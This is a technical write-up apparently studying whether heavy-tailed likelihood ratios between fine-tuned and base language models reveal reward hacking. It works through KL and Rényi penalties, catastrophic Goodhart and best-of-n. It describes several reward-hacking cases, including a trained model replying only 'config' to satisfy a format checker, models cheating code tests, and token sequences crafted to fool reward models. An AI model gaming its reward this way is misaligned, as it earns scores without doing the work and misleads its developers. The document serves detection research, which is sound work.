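# Measuring heavy-tailed likelihood ratios between fine-tuned and base language models

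## Likelihood ratios, reward hacking and heavy tails

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, then adjust it with further training, called fine-tuning, which makes some responses more likely and others less likely. A response's likelihood ratio is its probability after fine-tuning divided by its probability before. For a few responses, this ratio can be in the millions. Statisticians have long studied such ratios because extreme values make a common estimation method unreliable, and they have developed tools to measure how heavy the tail of extreme values is. The question is whether those tools can detect reward hacking, a failure of fine-tuning in which the model learns to earn high scores without doing the work the scores were meant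 to measure.

### The probability of a response

A model does not produce a response in one piece. It writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of the whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for readers with a statistical background. Write π0 for the base model, meaning the model before the training under study (it may already have gone through earlier rounds of fine-tuning), and π for the model afterwards. For a response y to a prompt x, the likelihood ratio is

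W = π(y|x) / π0(y|x).

In this example, the prompt is "Which planet is the largest?" and the response has three tokens: "Jupiter", an exclamation mark, and the end-of-text marker. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Token | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.693 |
| ! | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 | 3.912 |
| end marker | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
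| Whole response | 0.002 | 0.20 | 100 | 4.605 |

The likelihood ratio of the response is the product of its token ratios, so its log ratio is the sum of the token log ratios. These are natural logarithms, measured in nats. Here one token, the exclamation mark, accounts for most of the total.

The ratio W averages exactly 1 over responses written by the base model, provided that the base model gives some probability to everything the fine-tuned model can write. At most one base response in a hundred can therefore have a ratio of 100 or more. The average of the log ratio over responses written by the fine-tuned model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far fine-tuning has moved the model.

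### Training on a reward

Reinforcement learning fine-tunes a model by scoring its responses and raising the probability of those that score well. The score may come from a second model trained on human judgments of which of two responses is better, or from a program that checks the answer. In both cases the score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality the developers want.

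Since the proxy is imperfect, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the training program subtracts β times the log ratio at each token, while the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In theory, a single model maximizes this objective, and it multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) says the main purpose of the penalty is to keep the model near text like the reward model's training data, where the reward model's errors should be small.

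Nathan Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026. However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs on reasoning tasks that succeeded without it. The paper adds that the penalty limits the damage from a flawed proxy but does not fix the proxy.

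Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls or fails to rise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base model's behavior, and the model optimized for that proxy must earn less true reward than the base model did. The correlation requirement excludes scores that never measured anything useful.

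Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) document a clear case of reward hacking in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Each prompt combines a request with a constraint on the answer's form, and a program checks only the constraint. They trained five configurations of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on the program's verdict. On a separate benchmark, the average rate of satisfied constraints rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale of 1 to 10, as graded by another language model. The grader is also a stand-in for the true reward, though here the failures are plain to any reader. One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a sensible explanation that met the constraint, but after training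 its whole reply was "config".

### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that holds its extreme values. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition: a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows, so that e^(tx) times that probability grows without limit for every positive t. Other distributions are light-tailed. Three textbook distributions show how much the two kinds differ at extreme values.

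| Distribution | One draw in 100 exceeds | One in 10,000 exceeds | One in a million exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 2.33 | 3.72 | 4.75 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 4.61 | 9.21 | 13.8 |
| Pareto (minimum 1, k = 1/2) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

From the first column to the last, the normal value doubles, the exponential value triples and the Pareto value grows a hundredfold. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding x is x to the power −1/k, where k is the tail index. A larger k means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when k is at least 1/2, and the mean is also infinite when k is at least 1. When the sum of two independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution is very large, the cause is more likely to be one enormous draw than two fairly large ones.

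The logarithm of a Pareto variable with minimum 1 follows an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed. A ratio W can therefore have a heavy tail while its log ratio has a light one, and "heavy-tailed" refers throughout to W. Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a maximum response length can write only finitely many texts, so its reward scores have a maximum. The same is true of likelihood ratios. Calling either quantity heavy-tailed therefore means that a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range that matters.

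Statisticians care about the tails of probability ratios because of importance sampling, a method for estimating an average under one distribution (the target) using draws from another (the source). Each draw is weighted by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the source. When the source is the base model and the target is the fine-tuned model, this weight is W. The method fails when a few draws carry most of the total weight, which happens when the source rarely produces what the target produces often. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) gives an example with two exponential distributions, one three times as wide as the other. Even in this simple case, the weights have infinite variance, and the estimates still made big jumps after 100,000 draws. The paper's remedy includes a diagnostic, Pareto k-hat, which estimates k from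 the largest weights in the sample.

### The hypothesis

Suppose a flawed reward gives a high score to a kind of text that the base model almost never writes. Training on that reward makes such text common. W is then very large on those responses but may stay near 1 on ordinary ones, so the exploit should show up as a heavy tail in the distribution of W.

Laidlaw and colleagues come closest to stating this idea. In their traffic simulation, the proxy reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the optimized policy had its cars block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the exploit was very unlikely under a base policy modeled on them. They report that hacking policies in their other test environments, including language-model training, also usually reached situations with high proxy reward and low true reward that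 the base policy was very unlikely to reach.

For EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, researchers fine-tuned an open model on programs that cheat their automatic tests, then measured how often it cheated in new ways on new problems. The rate rose from about 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last, roughly a 2,000-fold increase. That factor equals the average of W over the early model's cheating responses, so at least some individual responses have ratios that large. The factor is rough because the starting rate rests on a handful of successes in about 10,000 attempts. The researchers trained the model to imitate exploits directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with a reward would have led it to the same behavior.

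Training programs already compute the KL divergence, but it can be small even when some texts have very large likelihood ratios. Kwa and colleagues calculate it for a model that writes one particular text, of base probability q, a fraction α of the time and otherwise copies the base model. If α is small but much larger than q, the KL divergence is roughly α log(α/q). If q is one in a billion and α is one in a hundred, the ratio for that text is 10 million, but the KL divergence is only about 0.16 nats. A harmless drift can produce the same KL divergence. If the log ratio followed a normal distribution with a KL divergence of 0.16, only one response in a hundred from the fine-tuned model would have a ratio above 4.4.

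*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relates the KL divergence, which is the mean of the log ratio, to the ratio's tail. It proves that the probability of the ratio reaching a given size N, which it calls the coverage profile, is at most the KL divergence divided by log(N/e). For a KL divergence of 0.16 nats and an N of 10 million, the bound is about 1%, almost exactly the rate at which the imaginary model writes its exploit. A small KL divergence therefore limits how often huge ratios occur but does very little to limit their size.

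The average of W itself over the fine-tuned model's responses reacts far more strongly than the KL divergence. In the example above, it is about 100,000. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use this average in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, where they argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent this kind of over-optimization. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar case for the chi-squared divergence, which is this average minus 1, because its penalty grows exponentially with the log ratio while the KL penalty grows only linearly. In their language-model experiment, though, the chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty. The median true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 with no penalty.

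Some exploits are visible in the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model scored highly and found one with a log probability of about −1,340 under their base model. Writing it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence above 13 nats, which anyone monitoring the run would notice. The hypothesis is therefore most useful for exploits that are improbable under the base model but not gibberish, and that appear in a minority of responses.

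An exploit also need not be improbable token by token. In the smallest model that Yoon and colleagues trained, the average log probability per token under the original model fell from −1.50 to −5.91 as the hacking set in, so a typical token became about 80 times less probable. They scored the replies against the request without its constraint, so these figures are not the denominator of W, but the direction fits the hypothesis. They then added a bonus for replies with high probability under the original model. The average rose to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, a larger drop than before, because the model now produced long, repetitive text. Once a phrase has begun to repeat, its continuation is easy to predict, and a token that is already probable under the base model cannot have a large ratio.

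### Rival explanations

A heavy tail could have causes other than a flawed reward. The most obvious is harmless change, since useful training also makes rare texts common. One prompt in the study by Yoon and colleagues requested definitions of four musical forms, in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The hacked reply used the marks but only named the forms, while a model trained with the corrected reward used the marks and supplied the definitions. The original model had ignored the instruction, so both replies contain a string to which it apparently gave a low probability, and a large ratio at those tokens does not distinguish the good reply from the bad one. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an online post about a small model that plays the word game, tests this problem directly, with honest policies as controls. Importance weights broke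 down for every confirmed hacker, but also for the best honest player.

If a hacked model has a heavier tail than one that doesn't hack, another possible explanation is simply that it has moved further from its base. Longer training or a weaker KL penalty spreads out all the log ratios, and hacking tends to get worse under the same conditions. When Yoon and colleagues raised the KL coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.05, answer quality returned to its original level, but almost all of the gain in satisfied constraints disappeared. A fair comparison therefore needs pairs of models at a similar distance from their base. Distance alone does not prove harm, and some of the developers who dropped the KL penalty argue that a large divergence is acceptable when it supports better reasoning.

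Text length complicates both comparisons. The log ratio is a sum over tokens, so an average of 0.05 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 20 tokens and 50 nats over 1,000, which corresponds to a W of about 5 × 10^21. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the KL divergence between a trained model and its data source grew in proportion to text length, but the coverage profile at a fixed N did not. Longer text therefore does not necessarily make every tail heavier. But hacking often changes length too. In Yoon and colleagues' smallest model, the average reply shrank from 485 tokens to 152 under the plain reward and grew to 1,677 under the likelihood bonus. Multiplying average length by average log probability gives very rough totals of −730 nats for the original replies, −900 for the short hacked ones and −1,140 for the repetitive ones. By this estimate, the repetitive replies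 are the least probable as whole texts even though they are the most probable per token.

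## How training on a reward shapes the tail of the ratio

The objective of average reward minus β times the KL divergence has an exact solution that determines the likelihood ratio of every response. Anyone who knows the distribution of the proxy reward over the base model's responses can therefore calculate the tail of W without training a model. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, so the calculation describes the model that training moves toward rather than the model it produces.

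### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and write r for the proxy reward of a response. Training maximizes the average of r − β log W over the fine-tuned model's responses. Let Z be the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses, and define a candidate model

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any model π, the objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique maximum. At that maximum,

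W = exp(r/β) / Z, and log W = r/β − log Z.

The log ratio is the proxy reward, rescaled and shifted, and the true reward does not appear in the formula. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, shows that if the base model gives two outputs the same probability, their relative probability after training depends only on the difference between their proxy rewards. Training then favors the worse output whenever the proxy scores it higher.

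### From the reward's tail to the ratio's tail

W exceeds a value w exactly when r exceeds β log(wZ). Suppose the chance that r exceeds t under the base model is exp(−λt), an exponential tail. Substituting one expression into the other gives

chance that W exceeds w = (wZ)^(−λβ),

which is a Pareto tail with k = 1/(λβ). A light-tailed reward has produced a heavy-tailed ratio, because W grows exponentially with the reward.

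W has an even heavier tail over responses drawn from the fine-tuned model, because that model generates each response W times as often as the base model does. The reward's tail under the fine-tuned model is exp(−(λ − 1/β)t), and the same substitution gives a tail index of 1/(λβ − 1), which equals k/(1 − k), where k is the index under base samples. This relation holds for any ratio with a power-law tail, however the model was trained. Since W averages 1 over base responses, k cannot exceed 1, but the index under fine-tuned samples has no upper limit.

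The table shows the case λ = 1, where the average reward under the base model is 1, for a strong and a weaker penalty.

| Quantity | β = 4 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 1.33 | 3 |
| W for a response with reward 10 | 9.1 | 262 |
| Average reward after training | 1.33 | 3 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.046 | 0.90 |
| k under base samples | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| k under fine-tuned samples | 0.33 | 2 |

With β = 1.5, the KL divergence is only 0.90 nats, but the variance of W under the base model and the mean of W under the fine-tuned model are both infinite. Both are infinite whenever β is 2 or less. When β is 1 or less, Z is also infinite and the objective has no maximum.

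If r is instead normally distributed under the base model, with standard deviation σ, then log W is also normal, with standard deviation s = σ/β, so W is lognormal. All moments of W are finite and the tail index is 0 in the limit, but the tail can approach this limit slowly. With s = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 2 nats, the local slope of the tail matches k = 0.75 at the top one percent of base responses, k = 0.5 at one in 10,000 and k = 0.4 at one in a million.

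KL divergence limits how much training can raise the average reward when the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base model, meaning that its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the increase is at most √(2σ² · KL). The normal reward attains this bound, because training raises its mean by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²).

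If the reward lies between 0 and some maximum R, then Z is at least 1 and W is at most exp(R/β), so the ratio is bounded and cannot have a true power-law tail. For a pass-or-fail reward with β = 0.05, however, the bound is about 485 million, which few practical samples would reach.

The remaining case is a reward whose tail is heavier than exponential, such as a lognormal or Pareto reward. The average of exp(r/β) is then infinite for every positive penalty strength β, so Z is infinite and no optimum exists. In practice, a maximum response length keeps Z finite, but the few highest-scoring texts account for most of it.

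### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily small.

The proof constructs that distribution by raising the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, while leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. Values above t average more than t, so they contribute at least c to the mean. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about c/t times log(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises, while the contribution to the mean stays at least c.

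Suppose that under the base model the reward exceeds t with probability t^(−2) for t above 1, so the mean reward is 2 and a reward above 10,000 has probability one in 100 million. If fine-tuning raises that probability to 0.001, W is 100,000 on those responses. They add 0.001 × log(100,000), or 0.0115 nats, to the KL divergence, and the slight loss of probability everywhere else subtracts 0.0010, for a total of 0.0105. Rewards above 10,000 average 20,000, so the mean reward rises by about 20. If the reward were instead normal with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats could raise the mean by at most 0.145.

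The next table repeats the calculation with a lower and a higher threshold.

| Reward above | Base probability | New probability | W there | KL divergence | Rise in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 19.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.0105 | 20.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.00001 | 10 million | 0.00015 | 20.0 |

Models that use rarer exploits have a smaller KL divergence from the base model. For each of these models, the likelihood ratio W takes only two values, a huge one on the exploit and one slightly below 1 everywhere else. W therefore has no power-law tail, even though the reward does. A sample of ordinary size from the base model would miss the huge value.

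Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where a quantity is light-tailed under the base model. A bounded KL divergence then allows only a bounded change in the quantity's mean, and the change goes to zero with the divergence. Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. Because each new token simply extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text, a model can multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by the same factor.

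Together the three theorems establish what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some models have a very high average proxy reward but almost no KL divergence from the base model and no more true reward than it has. The argument doesn't assume anything about how the error relates to the true reward, because Theorem 2 keeps the true reward close to the base model's regardless.

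Their other theorems do assume that the error is independent of the true reward. Two of them replace the KL penalty with a simpler model of optimization, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold.

| Result | How optimization proceeds | Tail of the error | Independence needed | Average true reward in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems 1–3 | KL divergence shrinks to zero | Heavy | No | No higher than the base model's |
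| Theorem 4 | KL penalty, β shrinks to zero | Light | Yes | Grows without limit |
| Theorem 5 | Rising threshold | Heavy, and well heavier than the true reward's | Yes | Equal to the base model's |
| Theorem 6 | Rising threshold | Lighter than any exponential | Yes | Grows without limit |

Theorems 4 and 6 also assume that the true reward has no upper bound. Theorem 4 holds because exp(r/β) splits into one factor for the error and one for the true reward. When the error and the true reward are independent, the average true reward after training is the same as it would be without the error. The exponential reward is light-tailed by the standard definition, but its optimum disappears once β falls to 1/λ, so the limit of small β makes sense only for lighter tails, such as a normal tail.

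In Theorem 5, a very high proxy score almost always comes from one very large error, so it carries no information about the true reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the tail of the error determines whether pushing a measure to extremes is harmless, useless or harmful.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. They give an example in which the true reward and the error both have light tails. The true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores come almost entirely from responses of middling quality. They say the average true reward approaches 0 as the proxy score rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because very high scores are more likely for responses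 at the top of the middle range. In either case, the true reward stops improving while the proxy keeps rising.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two further cases. In the first, the true reward and the error are jointly normal and the true reward has the larger variance. The average true reward then keeps growing in proportion to the proxy threshold, whatever the correlation between them. In the second, the true reward follows an exponential distribution and the error a Pareto distribution, linked so that large errors tend to accompany low true rewards. The average true reward then falls toward its minimum of zero, roughly as the threshold to the power −1/k, where k is the tail index of the error. With a threshold of 100 and an error that starts at 1, the average is about 0.0001 for k = 1/2 and 0.00000001 for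 k = 1/4. The lighter tail (k = 1/4) therefore gives the lower average true reward, the reverse of the pattern under independence. The outcome depends on how the error and the true reward are related as well as on how heavy the error's tail is.

Even if a bad model exists, training may not produce it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their low-KL models are one of many families of high-scoring models, and that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They expect trouble mainly where developers hold the KL divergence near a fixed value. Suppose a model can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it hacks and how extreme its hacks are. With the KL divergence fixed, it can offset more extreme hacks by hacking less often or by lowering quality. Lowering quality has less of a downside once the average proxy reward is already large. This is an informal argument about a toy model,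 and the reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return a given response only if that response is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n times π0(y|x). W therefore never exceeds n, no matter how bad the reward is or how heavy its tail is.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact best-of-n probabilities when no two responses have the same reward. Let F be the chance that a response from the base model scores no higher than y, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability F^n − G^n. Dividing by π0(y|x), which equals F − G, gives the likelihood ratio as a sum of n terms, each at most 1.

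They also correct a formula that many earlier papers used for the KL divergence of best-of-n. The formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound, and the actual divergence can be far smaller. For n = 1,000, the bound is 5.9 nats. If the base model has only two possible responses, each with probability one half, W cannot exceed 2, and the KL divergence stays below 0.69 nats for every n. Mroueh extends the bound to other divergences. For the chi-squared divergence it is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so the average of W over the selected responses is at most about n/2.

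The ratio cannot exceed n, but a finite sample of ratios can still look heavy-tailed. When each response is improbable, W is close to n × F^(n−1). For n = 1,000, about one base response in 145 has a ratio above 1, one in 217 a ratio above 10 and one in 434 a ratio above 100. The chance of exceeding a threshold therefore falls only threefold as the threshold rises from 1 to 100, even though no ratio can exceed 1,000. If the sample comes mostly from the range where this decline is slow, an estimator may return a large k.

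A limit on W also limits how far selection can magnify the proxy's errors. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy over base responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error over the new model's responses is at most ε times the square root of the average of W over those responses. For best-of-n, that factor grows with the square root of n and is about 22 for n = 1,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that actual losses can grow at this rate by constructing cases in which best-of-n falls short of the best model by at least about 0.17 × √n × ε, or 5.3ε for n = 1,000.

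Reward hacking is easy to produce under best-of-n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and used a reward model's scores as the proxy reward. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the top-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the proxy rose. As n increased, the true reward rose and then fell. When the two rewards differed only for the top 5% of responses, a softer selection rule already earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n at an n of roughly 50, where no likelihood ratio can exceed about 50.

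They saw the same rise and fall in a less artificial setting, where they trained small proxy models on the preferences of a larger reward model, which served as the true reward. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels. But some proxies disagreed with the true reward from the start, so any selection lowered it. Their theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", proves only that, under its conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, and it may have none.

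### Chi-squared penalties

Suppose training instead maximizes the average reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence (the average of W over the fine-tuned model's responses, minus 1). The optimum is

W = (r − t)/β where r exceeds t, and W = 0 elsewhere,

with t chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio is now linear in the reward, so it inherits the reward's tail index. A Pareto reward with k = 0.3 gives a ratio with k = 0.3, and an exponential reward gives a ratio with an exponential tail, for which k = 0. For the exponential reward with λ = 1 and β = 1.5, a response with reward 10 has a ratio of 7, compared with 262 under the KL penalty. At reward 20 the ratios are 14 and about 206,000.

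The table sets the three methods side by side.

| Reward under the base model | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, from 0 to R | W at most exp(R/β) | W at most about 1 + R/β | W at most n |
| Normal | Lognormal W, k = 0 in the limit | Normal tail, k = 0 | W at most n |
| Exponential, rate λ | k = 1/(λβ) | Exponential tail, k = 0 | W at most n |
| Pareto, index k | No optimum | Same k, which must be below 1/2 | W at most n |

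The entries for bounded rewards correspond to a result of Huang and colleagues, who analyze a penalty that adds the chi-squared and KL divergences. The chi-squared term keeps large ratios down. The KL term keeps every response's probability above zero at the optimum, as their training method requires. With R/β equal to 10, the limit on W is about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone and about 11 under the mixed penalty, up to constant factors. They describe the mixed penalty as leading to a "more heavy-tailed" distribution of responses, meaning that it leaves more probability on lower-scoring responses. Its ratios, however, have a lighter tail than those under the KL penalty alone.

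*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem for all Rényi divergences, which weight large ratios more heavily as their order α increases. The KL divergence is the limiting case α = 1, and α = 2 is equivalent to the chi-squared divergence. For a fixed budget, the optimal ratio W is proportional to (r − t) to the power 1/(α − 1), and zero for rewards below t. A Pareto reward with index k therefore gives a ratio with index k/(α − 1), so the same reward can produce very different tails depending on the developer's choice of penalty.

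For the three models with reward tail t^(−2), the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100 while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. With β = 1, the penalty would be 50, more than the gain of 20, so none of the three would be worth adopting. If the reward's tail is lighter than t^(−2), the chi-squared divergence required for the same gain increases as the exploit gets rarer. If the tail is heavier, the required divergence falls, and a rare exploit can again be worth adopting despite the penalty.

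*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy" in a different sense. It compares exponential with linear reweighting for selecting among sampled responses, and proposes a rule that moves between them prompt by prompt. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it calls their tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. It recommends the cautious linear rule in that case and the aggressive exponential rule when high scores are rare. A heavy tail in this sense goes with the smallest ratios, because when nearly every response scores close to 1, exp(r/β) is close to Z for nearly all of them and W is close to 1.

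### What the tail-aware bounds add

Mroueh's square-root bound covers only sub-Gaussian rewards, and Kwa and colleagues show that no bound based on KL divergence can exist for heavy-tailed ones. Zhang and colleagues extend the guarantees to heavier tails by changing the divergence. They consider sub-Weibull rewards, for which the probability of a value beyond t is at most 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some constant K. The sub-Gaussian case is θ = 2, the exponential case is θ = 1, and θ < 1 allows heavy tails.

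Their main result on fine-tuning bounds the gain in average proxy reward, for any model, by a constant multiple of

2^(1/θ) × (D + C)^(1/θ) + 2,

where D is the Rényi divergence of some order above 1 and C depends only on that order and on θ. A fixed Rényi budget thus rules out unlimited growth of the proxy reward. For best-of-n, where D is at most log n, the gain grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). Between n = 10 and n = 1,000, log n triples, so the leading term grows by a factor of 1.7 when θ = 2 and by a factor of 9 when θ = 1/2.

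These bounds have three limits. The added constants keep the bound above zero even when the fine-tuned model is identical to the base model, so the bound does not show that a small divergence means a small gain. The bounds also do not cover power-law rewards such as the t^(−2) example, which are not sub-Weibull for any θ. Most importantly, they limit only the proxy reward, not the true reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, which is correct for runaway proxy scores, but the true reward collapsed under best-of-n in experiments by Khalaf and colleagues.

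Zhang and colleagues also tested the penalties by fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model, with a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the fine-tuned model moved away from its base. Under Rényi penalties with orders from 2 to 10, the scores generally rose and leveled off.

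In a second experiment, they trained a model to attack a reward model by feeding it raw token sequences, including meaningless ones. Scores from an outside reward model again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but rose toward a plateau under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4. Both results fit the theory. However, every run used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. Part of the benefit may come from the model staying closer to the base model. The experiments examined the tails of the rewards and did not estimate the tail index of W.

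### Heavy ratios without hacking, and hacking without heavy ratios

Under a KL penalty, a perfectly accurate reward can produce a heavy-tailed ratio. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward and both follow the exponential distribution with λ = 1. At β = 1.5, the ratio W has a tail index of 0.67 under base samples and 2 under fine-tuned samples, while mean true quality rises from 1 to 3. W would have the same tail if the same scores were unrelated to quality.

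Accurate pass-or-fail rewards can have the same effect once a sample covers many prompts. Suppose a program checks answers without error, the penalty is negligible, and the base model's success rate p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across prompts. Training then makes every answer correct, so W is 1/p for each answer. The probability that W exceeds w is 1/w over the fine-tuned model's answers, which gives k = 1. For samples from the base model, k is 1/2. The tail comes from the prompts that the base model seldom solved, where training helped most.

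A heavy tail does not necessarily mean harm, even when it comes entirely from reward error. For example, suppose the true reward is standard normal and the error added to it is independent, with an exponential tail and λ = 1. At β = 1.5, the error alone determines the tail index of 0.67, but the average true reward still rises by 0.67 standard deviations, as the argument behind Theorem 4 implies.

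Hacking can also occur with modest ratios. If the base model already writes an exploit in 1% of its responses, no training method can raise the exploit's probability more than a hundredfold. Suppose the exploit has the highest proxy reward and no true value. Best-of-n with n = 500 then returns it more than 99% of the time, with a ratio of about 99. In the threshold model of Theorem 5, W takes the same value on every response the new model can write, so the ratio has no tail. The true reward still falls back to the base model's level.

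Hacking under a KL penalty can also occur when rewards are light-tailed. When the true reward and the proxy are jointly normal, training shifts the average true reward by their covariance divided by β. For example, if the true reward has variance 1, the proxy's error has variance 4 and the covariance between them is −1.5, then the proxy's covariance with the true reward is −0.5. At β = 1, the average true reward falls by half a standard deviation, while W is lognormal, with a limiting tail index of 0. The stricter definition of hacking from Laidlaw and colleagues would exclude this case because the proxy does not correlate positively with the true reward even before training. The 1% exploit can meet that definition if the proxy is accurate on the other 99% of responses.

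A heavy-tailed ratio is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reward hacking. Under the KL penalty, k = 1/(λβ) increases as the proxy scores spread more widely and as the penalty weakens. Two runs on the same accurate reward can have k values of 0.25 and 0.67 just because they use different β. Linking a large ratio to hacking requires a separate check of the true quality of the responses where it occurs.

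## Computing the ratio and choosing which model to sample

A language model can compute the exact probability of any text, including text that another model wrote, so W can be calculated for a single response without statistical estimation. The difficulties are scoring the same text in the same way under both models and choosing which model to sample responses from.

### The calculation

For one prompt, the procedure has four steps.

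1. Draw responses from the chosen sampling model and store the tokens themselves, not just the text.
2. Run the prompt and each response through the fine-tuned model. One pass gives the log probability of every response token, given the tokens before it.
3. Run exactly the same tokens through the base model.
4. At each token, subtract the base model's log probability from the fine-tuned model's. Add up the differences over the response, including the end marker but not the prompt or any padding.

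The sum of the per-token log-ratios is log W. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a training method, computes whole-response ratios this way and takes the exponential only at the last step, because W can be too large for the computer to store. Dividing every ratio by the largest in the sample also avoids the problem and leaves the tail index unchanged.

The sum of token log probabilities needs higher precision than the models use. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values near −700 are 4 apart. In this format, adding a token's log probability of −0.5 to a running total of −700 leaves the total at −700.

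Training logs often contain ratios other than W. Many compare the current model with the version that wrote the response a few updates earlier, not with the base model. Some methods take the geometric mean of the token ratios, which removes the effect of length. The training library verl also limits whole-response ratios to between e^(−20) and e^20, according to its *Rollout Correction* documentation. Reusing that code to measure a tail would record every ratio above e^20 as about 485 million.

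### Tokenizers and chat templates

Two models with different tokenizers split the same text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token. Fine-tuning normally keeps the tokenizer, but a similar problem arises when a program saves only the text and tokenizes it again later. The model may have generated a word as two tokens that the tokenizer encodes as one, in which case the program scores a sequence the model did not generate.

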